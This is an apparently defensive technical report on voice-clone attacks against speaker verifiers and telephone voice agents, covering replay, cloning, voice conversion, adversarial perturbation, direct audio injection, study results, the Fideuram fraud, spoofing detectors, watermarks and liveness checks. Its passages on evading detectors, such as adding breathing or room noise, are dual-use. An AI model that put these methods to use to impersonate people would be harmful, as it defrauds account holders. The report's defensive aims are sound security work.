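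The best voice clones now score higher on similarity tests than real recordings of the people they imitate. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that on a widely used benchmark, two real recordings of the same person have an average similarity of 0.755 in Chinese and 0.734 in English. Clones from Seed-TTS, one of the systems compared, averaged 0.796 and 0.762. This is probably because the test compares each clone with the recording it copies, and the clone picks up some of that recording's room, microphone and mood. A person's second recording may differ in all of these.

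Calibrating the scores doesn't solve the problem, because developers normally estimate the likelihood ratio from recordings of people. With clones, what matters is how much more often genuine callers match than clones do:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{clone} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{clone})} \times \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{clone})}$$

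Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of genuine callers, 0.01% of ordinary impostors and 82.7% of clones. The last two figures come from an experiment described below. If one caller in 100 is an ordinary impostor, a match cuts the chance that the caller is an impostor to about one in 940,000. If that one caller uses a clone instead, a match cuts the chance of a clone only from 1% to 0.87%, so it barely helps the agent rule one out.

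### Four ways to produce a matching voice

**Replay** is the oldest method. According to the threat survey by Kamel and colleagues, researchers first fooled a voice-authentication system with a recording in the 1990s. The attacker needs a recording of the principal saying words the agent will act on. A fixed passphrase makes this easy, because one recording works every time. Free-form requests make it harder, although someone who visits a house could probably record "unlock the front door" easily.

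**Text-to-speech cloning** lets the attacker choose what the cloned voice says. *De-AntiFake* (2025) explains that one network turns text into acoustic features, guided by an embedding of the principal's voice, and a vocoder turns those features into sound. The attacker needs a recording of the principal speaking, on any subject. Software can also write the replies during a call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, a research system that connects a language model and a speech synthesiser to a phone line and holds scam conversations by itself.

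Some cloning systems can work without a recording of the speaker. Qwen3-TTS, which *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested on several kinds of speech, has a mode that needs only a speaker embedding. If a verifier and a cloning system computed speaker embeddings with the same network, a leaked voiceprint might be enough to generate the voice.

**Voice conversion** replaces the timbre of the attacker's speech with the principal's and keeps the words. The attacker needs a sample of the principal's voice and, for a live call, software fast enough to convert speech as they talk. They can then answer an agent's questions as naturally as any other caller.

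**Machine-optimised distortion** exploits the verifier's network and need not sound like the principal at all. The attacker takes a recording $x$ and searches for a change $\delta$, small enough to escape a listener's notice, that moves the embedding $f(x + \delta)$ close enough to the voiceprint $c$:

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, c\big) \ge \theta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the verifier's threshold and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Kamel and colleagues conclude that these attacks work well when the attacker has full access to the network but often fail once a loudspeaker plays the audio. This is unsurprising because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone can all alter the signal more than $\delta$ does. Cloned speech requires no knowledge of the verifier, and the survey treats it as the more practical threat.

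An attacker can play the audio through a loudspeaker near the agent's microphone, or inject it directly by using software to feed a file or generated stream into a call or app in place of the microphone. A home speaker normally picks up only sound in the room, while a telephone agent receives a stream and can't determine what produced it. Direct injection leaves none of the loudspeaker traces that replay defences look for.

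| Method | What the attacker must have | How the audio arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of the principal saying usable words | Through the air or directly |
| Text-to-speech clone | A sample of the principal saying anything | Through the air or directly |
| Voice conversion | A sample of the principal, and a person to speak | Through the air or directly; suits live calls |
| Optimised distortion | Access to the verifier's network, or many attempts against it | Mostly directly |

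### How often verifiers accept cloned speech

Voice verifiers were vulnerable to spoofing well before the current cloning systems. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) cites early work in which impersonation and replay raised false acceptance rates to as high as 70%. It also cites a test in which one neural verifier had an equal error rate of 6.1% against human impostors and 32.6% against speech from Tacotron 2, an older synthesiser.

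Three studies give figures for newer systems. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used voice clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, made with three open-source systems. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used voice clones of 100 American public figures, made with a commercial system. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) used recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors.

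| Study | Cloning system | Speech from each target | Verifier | Threshold | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Bert-VITS2 | 20 minutes | ECAPA-TDNN | Admits 0.01% of impostors | 82.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-SoVITS | 20 minutes | ECAPA-TDNN | Admits 0.01% of impostors | 56.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | RVC (voice conversion) | 20 minutes | ECAPA-TDNN | Admits 0.01% of impostors | 43.1% |
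| Tang and Groh | Cartesia Sonic 3 | One recording, about 12 seconds | Four networks, including ECAPA-TDNN | Admits about 3% of different-speaker pairs | At least 92% |
| Kato | Seed-VC (voice conversion) | A sample, with no training on the target | ECAPA-TDNN | Set on real speech | About 68% |

Hong and colleagues tested clones at a strict threshold, the sort a bank might choose, and the verifier still accepted them 4,000 to 8,000 times as often as ordinary impostors. The clones' average similarity to their targets was between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the system, while genuine speakers typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A stricter threshold of 0.7 would reject many of the clones, but also many of the customers they imitate. The paper's abstract refers to commercial verifiers, but these results come from a network the researchers trained themselves. A bank's product may do better, particularly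 if it includes a spoofing detector.

Tang and Groh did not report an acceptance rate for clones, but their results imply that their four best verifiers matched at least about 92% of clones to the people they imitated. With a single threshold for real and cloned speech, those verifiers wrongly rejected between 2.7% and 3.6% of 900 same-speaker pairs, 400 of which included a clone. The 92% figure assumes that every rejected pair included a clone. The threshold was far more lenient than Hong and colleagues', which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

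The results also suggest that making a verifier more accurate does not by itself protect against clones. Across 11 speech models, those better at telling real speakers apart were also better at matching clones to their sources, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two rankings. A network that learns to recognise a voice despite changes of room, microphone and mood will presumably also ignore the small flaws in a clone.

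Kato studied how to detect unauthorized clones of voice actors' voices, where a match counts as a success. With its threshold set on real speech, the general-purpose verifier missed 32% of the Seed-VC clones and matched about 68% to their targets. Kato attributes the misses to a general difference between real and synthetic speech, not to a loss of information about the speaker.

Kato also found that about half of the clones of people outside the collection matched some enrolled actor. A verifier trained on Japanese voice actors reduced these accidental matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Accidental matches become more likely as more voiceprints are searched. A company's telephone agent should therefore ask callers which account they are calling about and compare their voices with that one voiceprint, rather than search every customer's voiceprint for the closest match.

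### How much speech a clone needs

Security companies and the press often say that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. For example, Xavier (2025) writes in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that three seconds can give an "85% voice match", citing the same reference as for a consumer survey by McAfee, which sells security software. Xavier doesn't specify the verifier, cloning system or threshold, so the figure doesn't show how often a clone would pass a voice check.

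Research supports the idea that a few seconds of audio can be enough for a close imitation. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.792 for voices cloned from about three seconds of audio, on the benchmark where real people score about 0.75. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), clones made with an older method from as little as one sentence all scored above 0.70 on ERes2NetV2, another verifier. These scores come from developers and researchers, and whether such clones would open an account depends on the bank's threshold. Tang and Groh's 12-second recordings are the shortest samples in the table above with a stated length.

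Attackers can find enough recorded speech to clone most people's voices without much difficulty. A voicemail greeting may be long enough. Executives, lawyers and politicians leave hours of clear recordings in interviews and conference talks.

### What human listeners notice

Staff may also miss cloned voices that get past the verifier. In the most useful peer-reviewed test, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two recorded responses from each person. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without mentioning AI. The median listener judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

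A separate group of 300 listeners judged whether each clip was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which detection was about 73% in both English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand improved it only slightly.

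In both Tang and Groh's study and Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners accepted clones roughly 85% as often as they accepted the real person. Tang and Groh's listeners heard a clone and a real recording as the same person in 59% of responses, and recognised two real recordings of one person 69% of the time. Both rates were lower than in Barrington and colleagues' study, which drew its recordings from a single set of recording tasks, whereas Tang and Groh's came from different interviews and podcasts.

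Tang and Groh suggest using this gap between people and machines as a defence. A verifier trained on listeners' judgments could flag clones that an ordinary verifier accepts but a person would hear as somebody else. However, listeners said "different" for 41% of clones and 31% of genuine pairs, so a verifier that copied them closely would also flag many real customers.

Clones are easier to detect when listeners can compare them with a real recording. Baroudi and colleagues played listeners a real clip and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. Listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS clones for the real clip in 27% to 36% of rounds, and clones from three other systems in at most 9%. They said afterwards that the clones lacked background noise and breathing and kept too steady a pace. The study had only three listeners, and someone answering a phone has no real clip to compare with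 the voice they hear.

Bhatti and colleagues tested conditions closer to a real scam call. Their 22 participants heard short scripts about bank fraud, tax debts and prizes, half read by people and half by synthetic voices, and classified only 37.5% correctly. Many relied on pauses and filler words to decide, but the researchers had written these into every script. The synthetic voices did not imitate specific people, so the study did not test whether listeners can recognise a friend's voice. It used only two human readers and two synthetic voices, so the below-chance score may also reflect those particular voices.

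*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a peer-reviewed study that used unfamiliar voices, cautions that a clone able to fool strangers may not fool a partner or close friend. But one of the largest known voice-cloning frauds fooled a man who knew the person whose voice was cloned.

### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, to send about €95 million abroad. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relied on two unnamed sources, he received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. The sources said the fraudsters had used AI to clone the lawyer's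 voice.

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an account in Corriere della Sera, reports that the message mentioned technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting itself, and that the sum was normal for that kind of deal. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then supplied the account details, and the chairman told Fideuram's finance director to make the transfers.

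Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. It recovered roughly €53 million, and Reuters reported that about €36 million was still missing in September, though these rounded figures don't quite add up to €95 million. Neither bank commented.

The cloned voice deceived a person, but no speaker verifier checked the call, so the case doesn't show how often one would have accepted the clone. The story also relied on factors such as the chairman's acquaintance with the lawyer and his wish to help the head of the parent company. These might influence an agent less, though a plausible story can also mislead a language model.

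The message, the call and the emails in this case all came from the fraudsters, but they seemed to corroborate one another. An agent that treats an incoming call as confirmation of an incoming message would make the same mistake, which is why call-back rules require the recipient to initiate contact.

The finance department's position is closer to a voice agent's. It received an order from the real chairman, who had the authority to give it. A perfect voice match would not have stopped the payment, just as it would not have stopped the Neitzels' daughter from ordering a doll house. Only a rule about the action itself, such as requiring a second approver for large transfers to new foreign accounts, could have done so.

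### When the deceived party is a machine

The other well-known thefts also relied on deceiving people. Kamel and colleagues list a British energy executive who transferred €220,000 in 2019 after hearing a chief executive's cloned voice, a bank in the United Arab Emirates that lost about $35 million in 2020, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup who sent $25 million in 2024 after a video call with fake colleagues. In 2025, according to Reuters, fraudsters imitating an Italian minister took nearly €1 million from a businessman, and the authorities later recovered the money.

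The clearest public examples on automated lines are demonstrations by journalists on their own accounts. In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used a clone of his voice to pass the voice check on Lloyds Bank's telephone line. The following month, a Guardian Australia journalist did the same on the self-service line of Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency. Cox also had to give his date of birth, and the Guardian journalist had to give a customer number. A determined fraudster would not find it hard to get those details, but the demonstrations do not show how often a thief would succeed.

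Public reports probably undercount attacks on automated voice checks. A deceived employee can describe the call and often remembers what seemed odd. But when a clone passes an automated check, the system records a successful match, and the bank may have no reason to examine the audio until the customer disputes a payment. Even then, it may be unable to tell whether the voice was a clone, a recording or the customer speaking live. An operator that wants to measure this risk would have to keep some audio from disputed calls, which would be subject to the same consent and retention duties as voiceprints.

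## Detecting synthetic speech in the audio

A spoofing detector classifies audio as genuine human speech or as spoofed. It needs no voiceprint because it detects traces of synthesis rather than identifying the speaker. An operator can run one alongside a speaker verifier, so that a clone has to both match the enrolled voice and pass as genuine human speech. The best detectors now have error rates of a few per cent on the main public test, but these are often several times higher on speech from other sources.

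### From audio to a spoofing score

Most current detectors have two parts. The first is a large speech model, such as Wav2Vec 2.0 or WavLM, trained on unlabelled recordings to predict hidden parts of the audio. It turns each slice of about 20 milliseconds into a list of numbers. The second is a smaller classifier that combines the lists for a whole clip into one score, with higher scores usually meaning that the speech is more likely to be genuine. Developers train the classifier, and often the speech model with it, on clips labelled genuine or spoofed.

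Rimon, Gal and Permuter (2025), in *Unmasking Deepfakes*, measured how much a speech model helps detect synthetic speech. They tested one classifier with three kinds of input on ASVspoof 5, the main public test. The equal error rate (EER) was 38.7% with a spectrogram, a chart of energy by time and frequency. It was 40.6% with a Wav2Vec 2.0 network that had no prior training and 26.4% with a pretrained one, so the benefit came from the pretraining rather than the network's design. Training on masked, filtered and compressed copies of the audio, among other changes, lowered the EER to 4.08%, and combining several such models lowered it to 2.71%.

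### Combining the score with the voice match

The simplest arrangement runs the two checks in sequence. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first classifies a clip as genuine or spoofed, then compares the voice with the enrolled one by averaging scores from three networks. It accepts the speaker only if the clip passes both checks. The operator can see which check failed, but wrongful rejections accumulate. If each check rejects 3% of genuine callers and their errors are unrelated, together they reject 5.9%. A yes-or-no first stage also discards information, because a clip that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily.

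The alternative is to weigh both scores together. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the best rule for doing so. There are three possibilities: the enrolled person is speaking, somebody else is speaking in their own voice, or the speech is spoofed. Let $L_{\text{spk}}$ be how many times likelier the audio is if it comes from the enrolled person than from somebody else, and $L_{\text{spf}}$ how many times likelier it is if it comes from the enrolled person than from a spoof. The system should accept when

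$$\pi_{\text{tar}} C_{\text{miss}} > \frac{\pi_{\text{non}} C_{\text{fa,non}}}{L_{\text{spk}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{spf}} C_{\text{fa,spf}}}{L_{\text{spf}}}$$

The three $\pi$ terms are the expected shares of genuine users, ordinary impostors and spoofs. The $C$ terms are the costs of rejecting a genuine user, accepting an impostor and accepting a spoof.

ASVspoof 5 sets the shares at 94.05%, 0.95% and 5%, and weights either kind of false acceptance ten times as heavily as a false rejection. The system should then accept a caller only if $0.9405 > 0.095/L_{\text{spk}} + 0.5/L_{\text{spf}}$. Suppose a caller's voice matches very well, with $L_{\text{spk}} = 1000$, but the audio is twice as likely if it is spoofed as if it is genuine, so $L_{\text{spf}} = 0.5$. The right-hand side comes to just over 1, so the system should refuse. A better voice match wouldn't change the decision, because the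 spoofing term alone is 1.

Developers often add or average the two scores, which would let the caller in because a very high match score outweighs a mildly bad spoofing score. Kurnaz and colleagues found that non-linear combinations consistently beat linear ones on ASVspoof 5. They also trained the two scoring modules together on a shared objective without changing the large networks beneath them. Other developers train one network to make the whole decision, but the operator then can't tell whether a voice mismatch or signs of synthesis caused a rejection.

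The shared objective was the architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF, which measures all three kinds of error however a system combines its scores:

$$\text{a-DCF}(\tau) = \alpha P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + (1-\gamma) P_{\text{fa,non}}(\tau) + \gamma P_{\text{fa,spf}}(\tau)$$

- $\tau$ is the acceptance threshold.
- $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine attempts by the enrolled person that the system rejects.
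- $P_{\text{fa,non}}$ is the share of other people's natural speech that it accepts.
- $P_{\text{fa,spf}}$ is the share of spoofed speech that it accepts.
- $W = \pi_{\text{non}} C_{\text{fa,non}} + \pi_{\text{spf}} C_{\text{fa,spf}}$ is the average cost per attempt of accepting everyone.
- $\alpha = \pi_{\text{tar}} C_{\text{miss}} / W$ is the weight on rejecting genuine users.
- $\gamma = \pi_{\text{spf}} C_{\text{fa,spf}} / W$ divides the remaining weight between spoofs and ordinary impostors.

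With the ASVspoof 5 values, $\alpha$ is about 1.58 and $\gamma$ about 0.84. A system that accepts everyone has an a-DCF of 1, and one that rejects everyone has an a-DCF of 1.58. A system that rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 1% of impostors and 2% of spoofs has an a-DCF of 0.05. Researchers usually report the minimum a-DCF, which uses the best threshold, chosen after seeing the results.

### What ASVspoof 5 tested

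ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting spoofed speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers made the fifth edition harder than earlier ones. Its speech comes from nearly 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio. The evaluation set for detectors has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 spoofed clips, and none of its 16 attacks appears in the training data.

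The people who built the attacks also tested their clones against a stand-in speaker verifier and stand-in detectors, and tuned their systems based on which clones got through. Seven of the 16 attacks add a filter designed to mislead the detector, the verifier or both. The organisers passed some clips through MP3, telephone codecs or a neural codec, which compresses sound with a neural network. They also trimmed the silence from both ends of each clip, because detectors in earlier research had learned to use it as a shortcut.

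Teams could enter a detector alone or a complete system that also verified the speaker. They were mostly limited to the organisers' data in the closed condition, but could add outside data and pretrained speech models in the open condition.

| System | Detector alone: EER | With speaker verification: minimum a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two reference systems | 29.1% | 0.574 |
| Best closed entry | 8.6% | 0.281 |
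| Best open entry | 2.6% | 0.076 |

A speaker verifier with no detector scored 0.687. Adding AASIST, a detector that had done well in earlier editions, improved the score only to 0.681, so an older detector can add almost nothing. The best open entries combined several systems built on pretrained speech models.

The organisers also calculated the actual cost, at a threshold fixed in advance. The best open detector had a minimum cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1.0, because it accepted every spoof at the fixed threshold. Thirteen other open entries had an actual cost of 1.0. The competition encouraged teams to submit calibrated likelihood ratios but didn't require them, and the leading teams submitted scores squeezed between 0 and 1 instead. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) note in a later journal paper on the results that simple processing of the scores can, in principle, fix poor calibration.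 But a buyer who uses a winning model with a default threshold could end up with no protection and would see no error message.

Error rates also vary widely between cloning systems. A detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but its EER for individual attacks ranged from 0.48% for XTTS, a voice-cloning model published in 2024, to 7.74% for YourTTS, published in 2022. So newer clones aren't always harder to detect, and an attacker who tries several free tools may well find one that a given detector is bad at detecting.

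### Unfamiliar generators and recordings

All the clips in ASVspoof 5 come from one collection of audiobook recordings, so a detector trained on part of the dataset and tested on the rest hears genuine speech similar to its training data, even when the attacks are new. Detectors tend to do much worse when the genuine speech changes as well.

Systems that verify speakers and reject spoofed speech can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) set out two tracks for the 2026 challenge, one for cloning voices from ordinary online recordings and one for building such verification systems. Farhadipour and colleagues entered the second, training their spoof detector on SpoofCeleb, a collection of real and cloned celebrity speech. On SpoofCeleb's test set, the detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.16%. The complete system's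 a-DCF, a weighted measure of errors where lower is better, was 0.046 on that set in the final results (0.038 in the team's own test). It rose to 0.192 on clones from the challenge's other track, 0.325 on the test set of a 2022 competition, and 0.409 on ASVspoof 5, about nine times the SpoofCeleb result.

The team's results table also lists two other entries, with costs of 0.042 and 0.027 on ASVspoof 5, so the collapse wasn't inevitable. Both of those entries cost more than 0.23 on the 2022 set, though. (The overall averages in that table do not follow from its other columns, so the individual figures are the ones to use.)

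Hong and colleagues, whose cloning experiment appears in the previous section, left a detector unchanged and added speech from eight newer generators to its test set, mostly closed commercial systems or online demonstrations. The EER rose from 0.83% to 24.8%. The expanded test had only 326 clips, so the second figure is uncertain by several points, but sampling error can't explain a thirtyfold rise.

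Broader comparisons show the same pattern:

- *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a leaderboard of detectors across many datasets, gives the open-source XLSR Mamba an average EER of 14.2%. With a single threshold for all the datasets together, the EER is 20.1%, so a threshold that works on one kind of speech may be wrong for another.
- *AUDETER* (2025) found that accuracy fell on recent speech generators. It also changed when the generator stayed the same and the genuine speech came from another collection.
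- *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, many of them on social media. Audio detectors' AUC, a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by about half compared with earlier benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about whether better training can close this gap. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that the problem is structural, because generators, languages, microphones and codecs combine in more ways than any training set can cover. It also argues that as generators improve, some synthetic speech will become statistically indistinguishable from real speech, particularly after a phone line has degraded both.

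The first half of that argument seems too pessimistic if the developer can keep retraining. *LJ-Spoof* (Subramani, Ali and Malik, 2026) cites a study of ten diffusion-based speech generators, which build sound by gradually removing noise. Existing detectors had blind spots in that study, but retraining restored their performance. The large gains from pretrained speech models in ASVspoof 5 support the same view. The second half is harder to answer, because no amount of data can separate real from synthetic speech if they sound identical. Even if retraining eventually closes every gap, the delay matters for a voice agent because an attacker can use a new generator on the day of its release, before the detector's developer has any examples of it.

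### What detectors respond to

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) traced the decisions of three detectors to particular moments in the audio. All three used WavLM and had error rates between 4.0% and 5.3% on ASVspoof 5. Three researchers listened to the most influential segments of 100 recordings and labelled what they heard.

The three detectors relied on different cues. The one with an AASIST classifier responded mostly to background sound and often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a deepfake. CA-MHFA responded to short flaws in individual speech sounds, such as a harsh "s". SLS was sensitive to the ends of words and to missing frequency bands. Natural breathing made all three more likely to classify speech as genuine, and clones with convincing breaths could fool them.

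The researchers then changed these features to check that they mattered. When they made the pauses resemble those in genuine speech, the AASIST-based detector accepted 99.99% of spoofs at its original threshold, up from 4.06%. SLS accepted 47%, while CA-MHFA hardly changed. The AASIST-based detector's EER rose only to 5.1%, so it could still rank spoofs below genuine speech, but its scores had all shifted upwards and the old threshold no longer worked. An attacker can't directly edit the detector's internal representation of the pauses, as the researchers did, but adding a little room noise to a clone might have some of the same effect.

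Silence in the recordings can also inflate a detector's test results. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) therefore includes test sets with the non-speech segments removed, which earlier work had found harder for detectors than the standard versions.

Compression causes the opposite error, where a detector flags a real customer as synthetic. Staněk and colleagues found that most of the confident mistakes involved heavily compressed audio, and that all three detectors treated damage from telephone codecs as evidence of synthesis. When loud passages were quietened and the whole clip was then amplified to even out the volume, the share of genuine clips flagged as synthetic rose from 4–5% to 8–12%. Many phones and call systems adjust volume in a similar way.

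In *Unified Shared Encoder*, by contrast, codecs mattered less than the choice of attack. EERs were between 2.9% and 3.5% for most codecs and 4.5% for the most compressed audio. These results are compatible because a codec that does little harm on average can still account for most of the confident errors. Detectors can also do worse on audio that differs from their training data. Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026), in *Spooftral*, trained a detector on studio speech from the 2019 ASVspoof competition. Its EER was 0.41% on that competition's test set but 6.46% on a later set of clips that had passed through telephone codecs, even though the training had included some compressed audio. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, tested 33 teams' detectors on more than 100,000 clips in several languages, with compression, resampling, noise and echo. They report that robust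 detection remains difficult.

**Neural processing of real speech** may lead detectors to flag it as fake. *AUDDT* (2025) concludes that detectors probably use traces of vocoders and neural codecs as a shortcut for spotting deepfakes, but a call app may use a neural codec on everybody's voice. Some researchers label genuine speech that has passed through such a codec as spoofed, so that detectors learn its traces. Subramani and colleagues label it genuine, because nobody has altered the words or the speaker. A voice agent needs their definition, since the other would lead it to reject real customers over the app they use. A neural noise remover might cause the same problem, which is another reason to split the audio at the microphone, as Gautam advises.

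### Audio language models as detectors

An agent that already sends audio to a language model could ask the model whether the voice is synthetic, but this works badly without special training. Weizman and colleagues tested how much information about spoofing survives inside Voxtral, an open audio language model. On ASVspoof 5, a simple classifier had an EER of 9.8% when trained on the output of the model's audio component and 19.1% when trained on its representations after the language layers. The language layers had learned to keep the meaning of speech and lost much of the fine acoustic detail.

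They then trained the model for the task, using the difference between its probabilities for "bonafide" and "spoof" as the score. This lowered the EER to 4.25%, compared with 5.08% for the audio component trained on its own. So the language layers can help once trained for the task, but the much smaller detectors from Rimon and colleagues (4.08%) and Staněk and colleagues (3.98%) did at least as well.

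*Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a clip came from the enrolled person, another person or a synthesiser. Before fine-tuning, two models were right 28% and 44% of the time, and fine-tuning raised both to about 85%. On a sample of ASVspoof 5, the best final version had a better a-DCF than three conventional combinations the researchers built (0.19 against 0.31 to 0.41) but a worse EER (22% against 13–14%), probably because the probability of an answer word is a poor score to set a threshold on. The best entry in the ASVspoof 5 competition reached an a-DCF of 0.076, although it had three recordings of each enrolled person and the language model had one.

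Training a model to explain its verdicts did not improve its overall accuracy. With the same training pairs, a model that gave only a verdict was right 86.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for one that learned to explain itself first. On the spoofing part of the task, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 72.6%. A further round of reinforcement learning raised spoofing accuracy to 89.0% and overall accuracy to 84.7%. The researchers have not yet checked whether the explanations are sound. For now, a dedicated detector takes less compute, is no less accurate and is easier to calibrate.

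### A million calls

Suppose a bank's telephone agent takes a million calls, of which 100 come from voice clones. Its detector misses 5% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine callers.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 95 | 5 |
| Genuine callers | 49,995 | 949,905 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 clones, but only about one flagged call in 527 is a clone. A flag raises the probability that a call is a clone from 0.01% to 0.19%. A stricter setting might flag only 0.1% of genuine callers but catch only half the clones, and the bank would still stop about 20 customers for each clone it caught.

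The a-DCF values above are based on 5% of attempts being spoofed, 500 times the share in this example. A system that minimises a-DCF at that rate may not be right for this bank, which should recalculate the threshold with its own estimates.

If the detector blocked every flagged call, it would turn away some 50,000 customers. If staff instead reviewed each flagged call for five minutes, they would spend more than 4,000 hours finding 95 clones. The same customers would probably be flagged repeatedly, because someone with a heavily compressed line may sound synthetic on every call.

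The same detector is useful as one signal among several. A flag can trigger a step-up check, such as a confirmation on the customer's registered phone, which takes a genuine caller a few seconds. A flag is also more likely to be right when other evidence already suggests fraud. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls ask to change where money goes, and 80 of the 100 clones are among them. The detector would flag 76 of those clones and 496 genuine callers, so about one flag in eight would be right.

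A pass deserves less trust than the table suggests. If the detector misses 5% of clones, a pass lowers the chance that the caller is a clone from one in 10,000 to about one in 190,000. But the results on unfamiliar data show that the miss rate may be different for the generator the attacker has chosen. Attackers can also call repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The agent should therefore still require every check that the request would otherwise need when a caller passes spoofing detection, and it should count failed attempts per account as well as per call.

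Storing the voice-match score and the spoofing score separately also helps staff see later why a call passed. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested a system that keeps several component scores beside the final one. When the researchers ranked clips by how doubtful the final score was, the most doubtful 10% contained 48% of the system's mistakes. The system was less accurate than a detector based on WavLM, with an EER of 8.4% against 6.7%, and the ranking used a threshold set on the same clips. Still, a bank with limited staff would do better to review borderline calls than random ones.

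### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark lets the company that generated the speech declare that it is synthetic, whereas a detector has to infer this. The generator adds a pattern that listeners can't hear but software with the right key can find. *Trustworthy voice biometrics in the age of generative AI* (Todisco, 2026) lists what a watermark needs, including resistance to ordinary audio processing and to deliberate removal, and enough capacity to carry useful information such as where the audio came from.

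A valid mark is strong evidence that at least some of the audio came from a particular generator, provided that the mark is hard to forge and false detections are very rare. Over a million calls, even one false detection per 10,000 would produce as many false alarms as there are clones in the example above. The mark doesn't show who was using the generator or whether they had permission. Someone who has lost their speech may talk through a licensed clone of their own voice, and a marked advert may be playing behind a genuine caller. If an agent expects live human speech, a mark is a good reason to require another form of proof. Marks may also help a home speaker ignore synthetic voices on television.

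An agent may find no mark because the voice is human, the generator adds no marks, the attacker removed the mark, or the agent lacks the key to read it. Attackers can choose open-source software and disable any marking in it. Even if 30% of the clones reaching a bank carried a readable mark, finding none would only lower the chance that a voice is cloned from one in 10,000 to about one in 14,000. *From Scores to Evidence* therefore treats a check with no key or no mark as unavailable, not as a pass.

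The same paper shows why a watermark can't replace a spoofing detector. The researchers put the same watermark on genuine and spoofed clips, then tried to separate the two groups using only the watermark score. The EER was 48.7%, close to guessing, because the score measured whether the watermark was present and carried almost no information about whether a person had spoken.

Provenance records attached to a file as signed data are even less useful here. A phone line or loudspeaker transmits only the sound, so the record never reaches the agent, whether the speech was honest or not.

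## Checking that a live person is speaking now

A recording of the principal's real voice contains no traces of synthesis, so a spoofing detector trained on clones may classify it as genuine. Liveness detection checks that speech comes from a person talking now, and not from a loudspeaker, file or generator. The available checks need different equipment and fail under different conditions:

| Check | Input | Hardware | Stops working when |
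|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker traces | Distortion and echo in the audio | One microphone | Devices are unfamiliar, or no loudspeaker is involved |
| Breath pops | Puffs of air on sounds such as "p" | A microphone near the mouth | The speaker is further away |
| Direction and distance | Differences between microphones | Two or more microphones | The room is new or noisy |
| Body sensors and radar | Vibration of the speaker's body | Earbuds, glasses or a radar unit | An impostor wears the device, or the attacker controls the sensor |
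| Random phrase | The words of the reply | None | Software can speak any text, or convert a voice, during the call |
| Vocal task | Damage to the voice during the task | Usually none | The cloning software can handle the task |

### Traces of a loudspeaker

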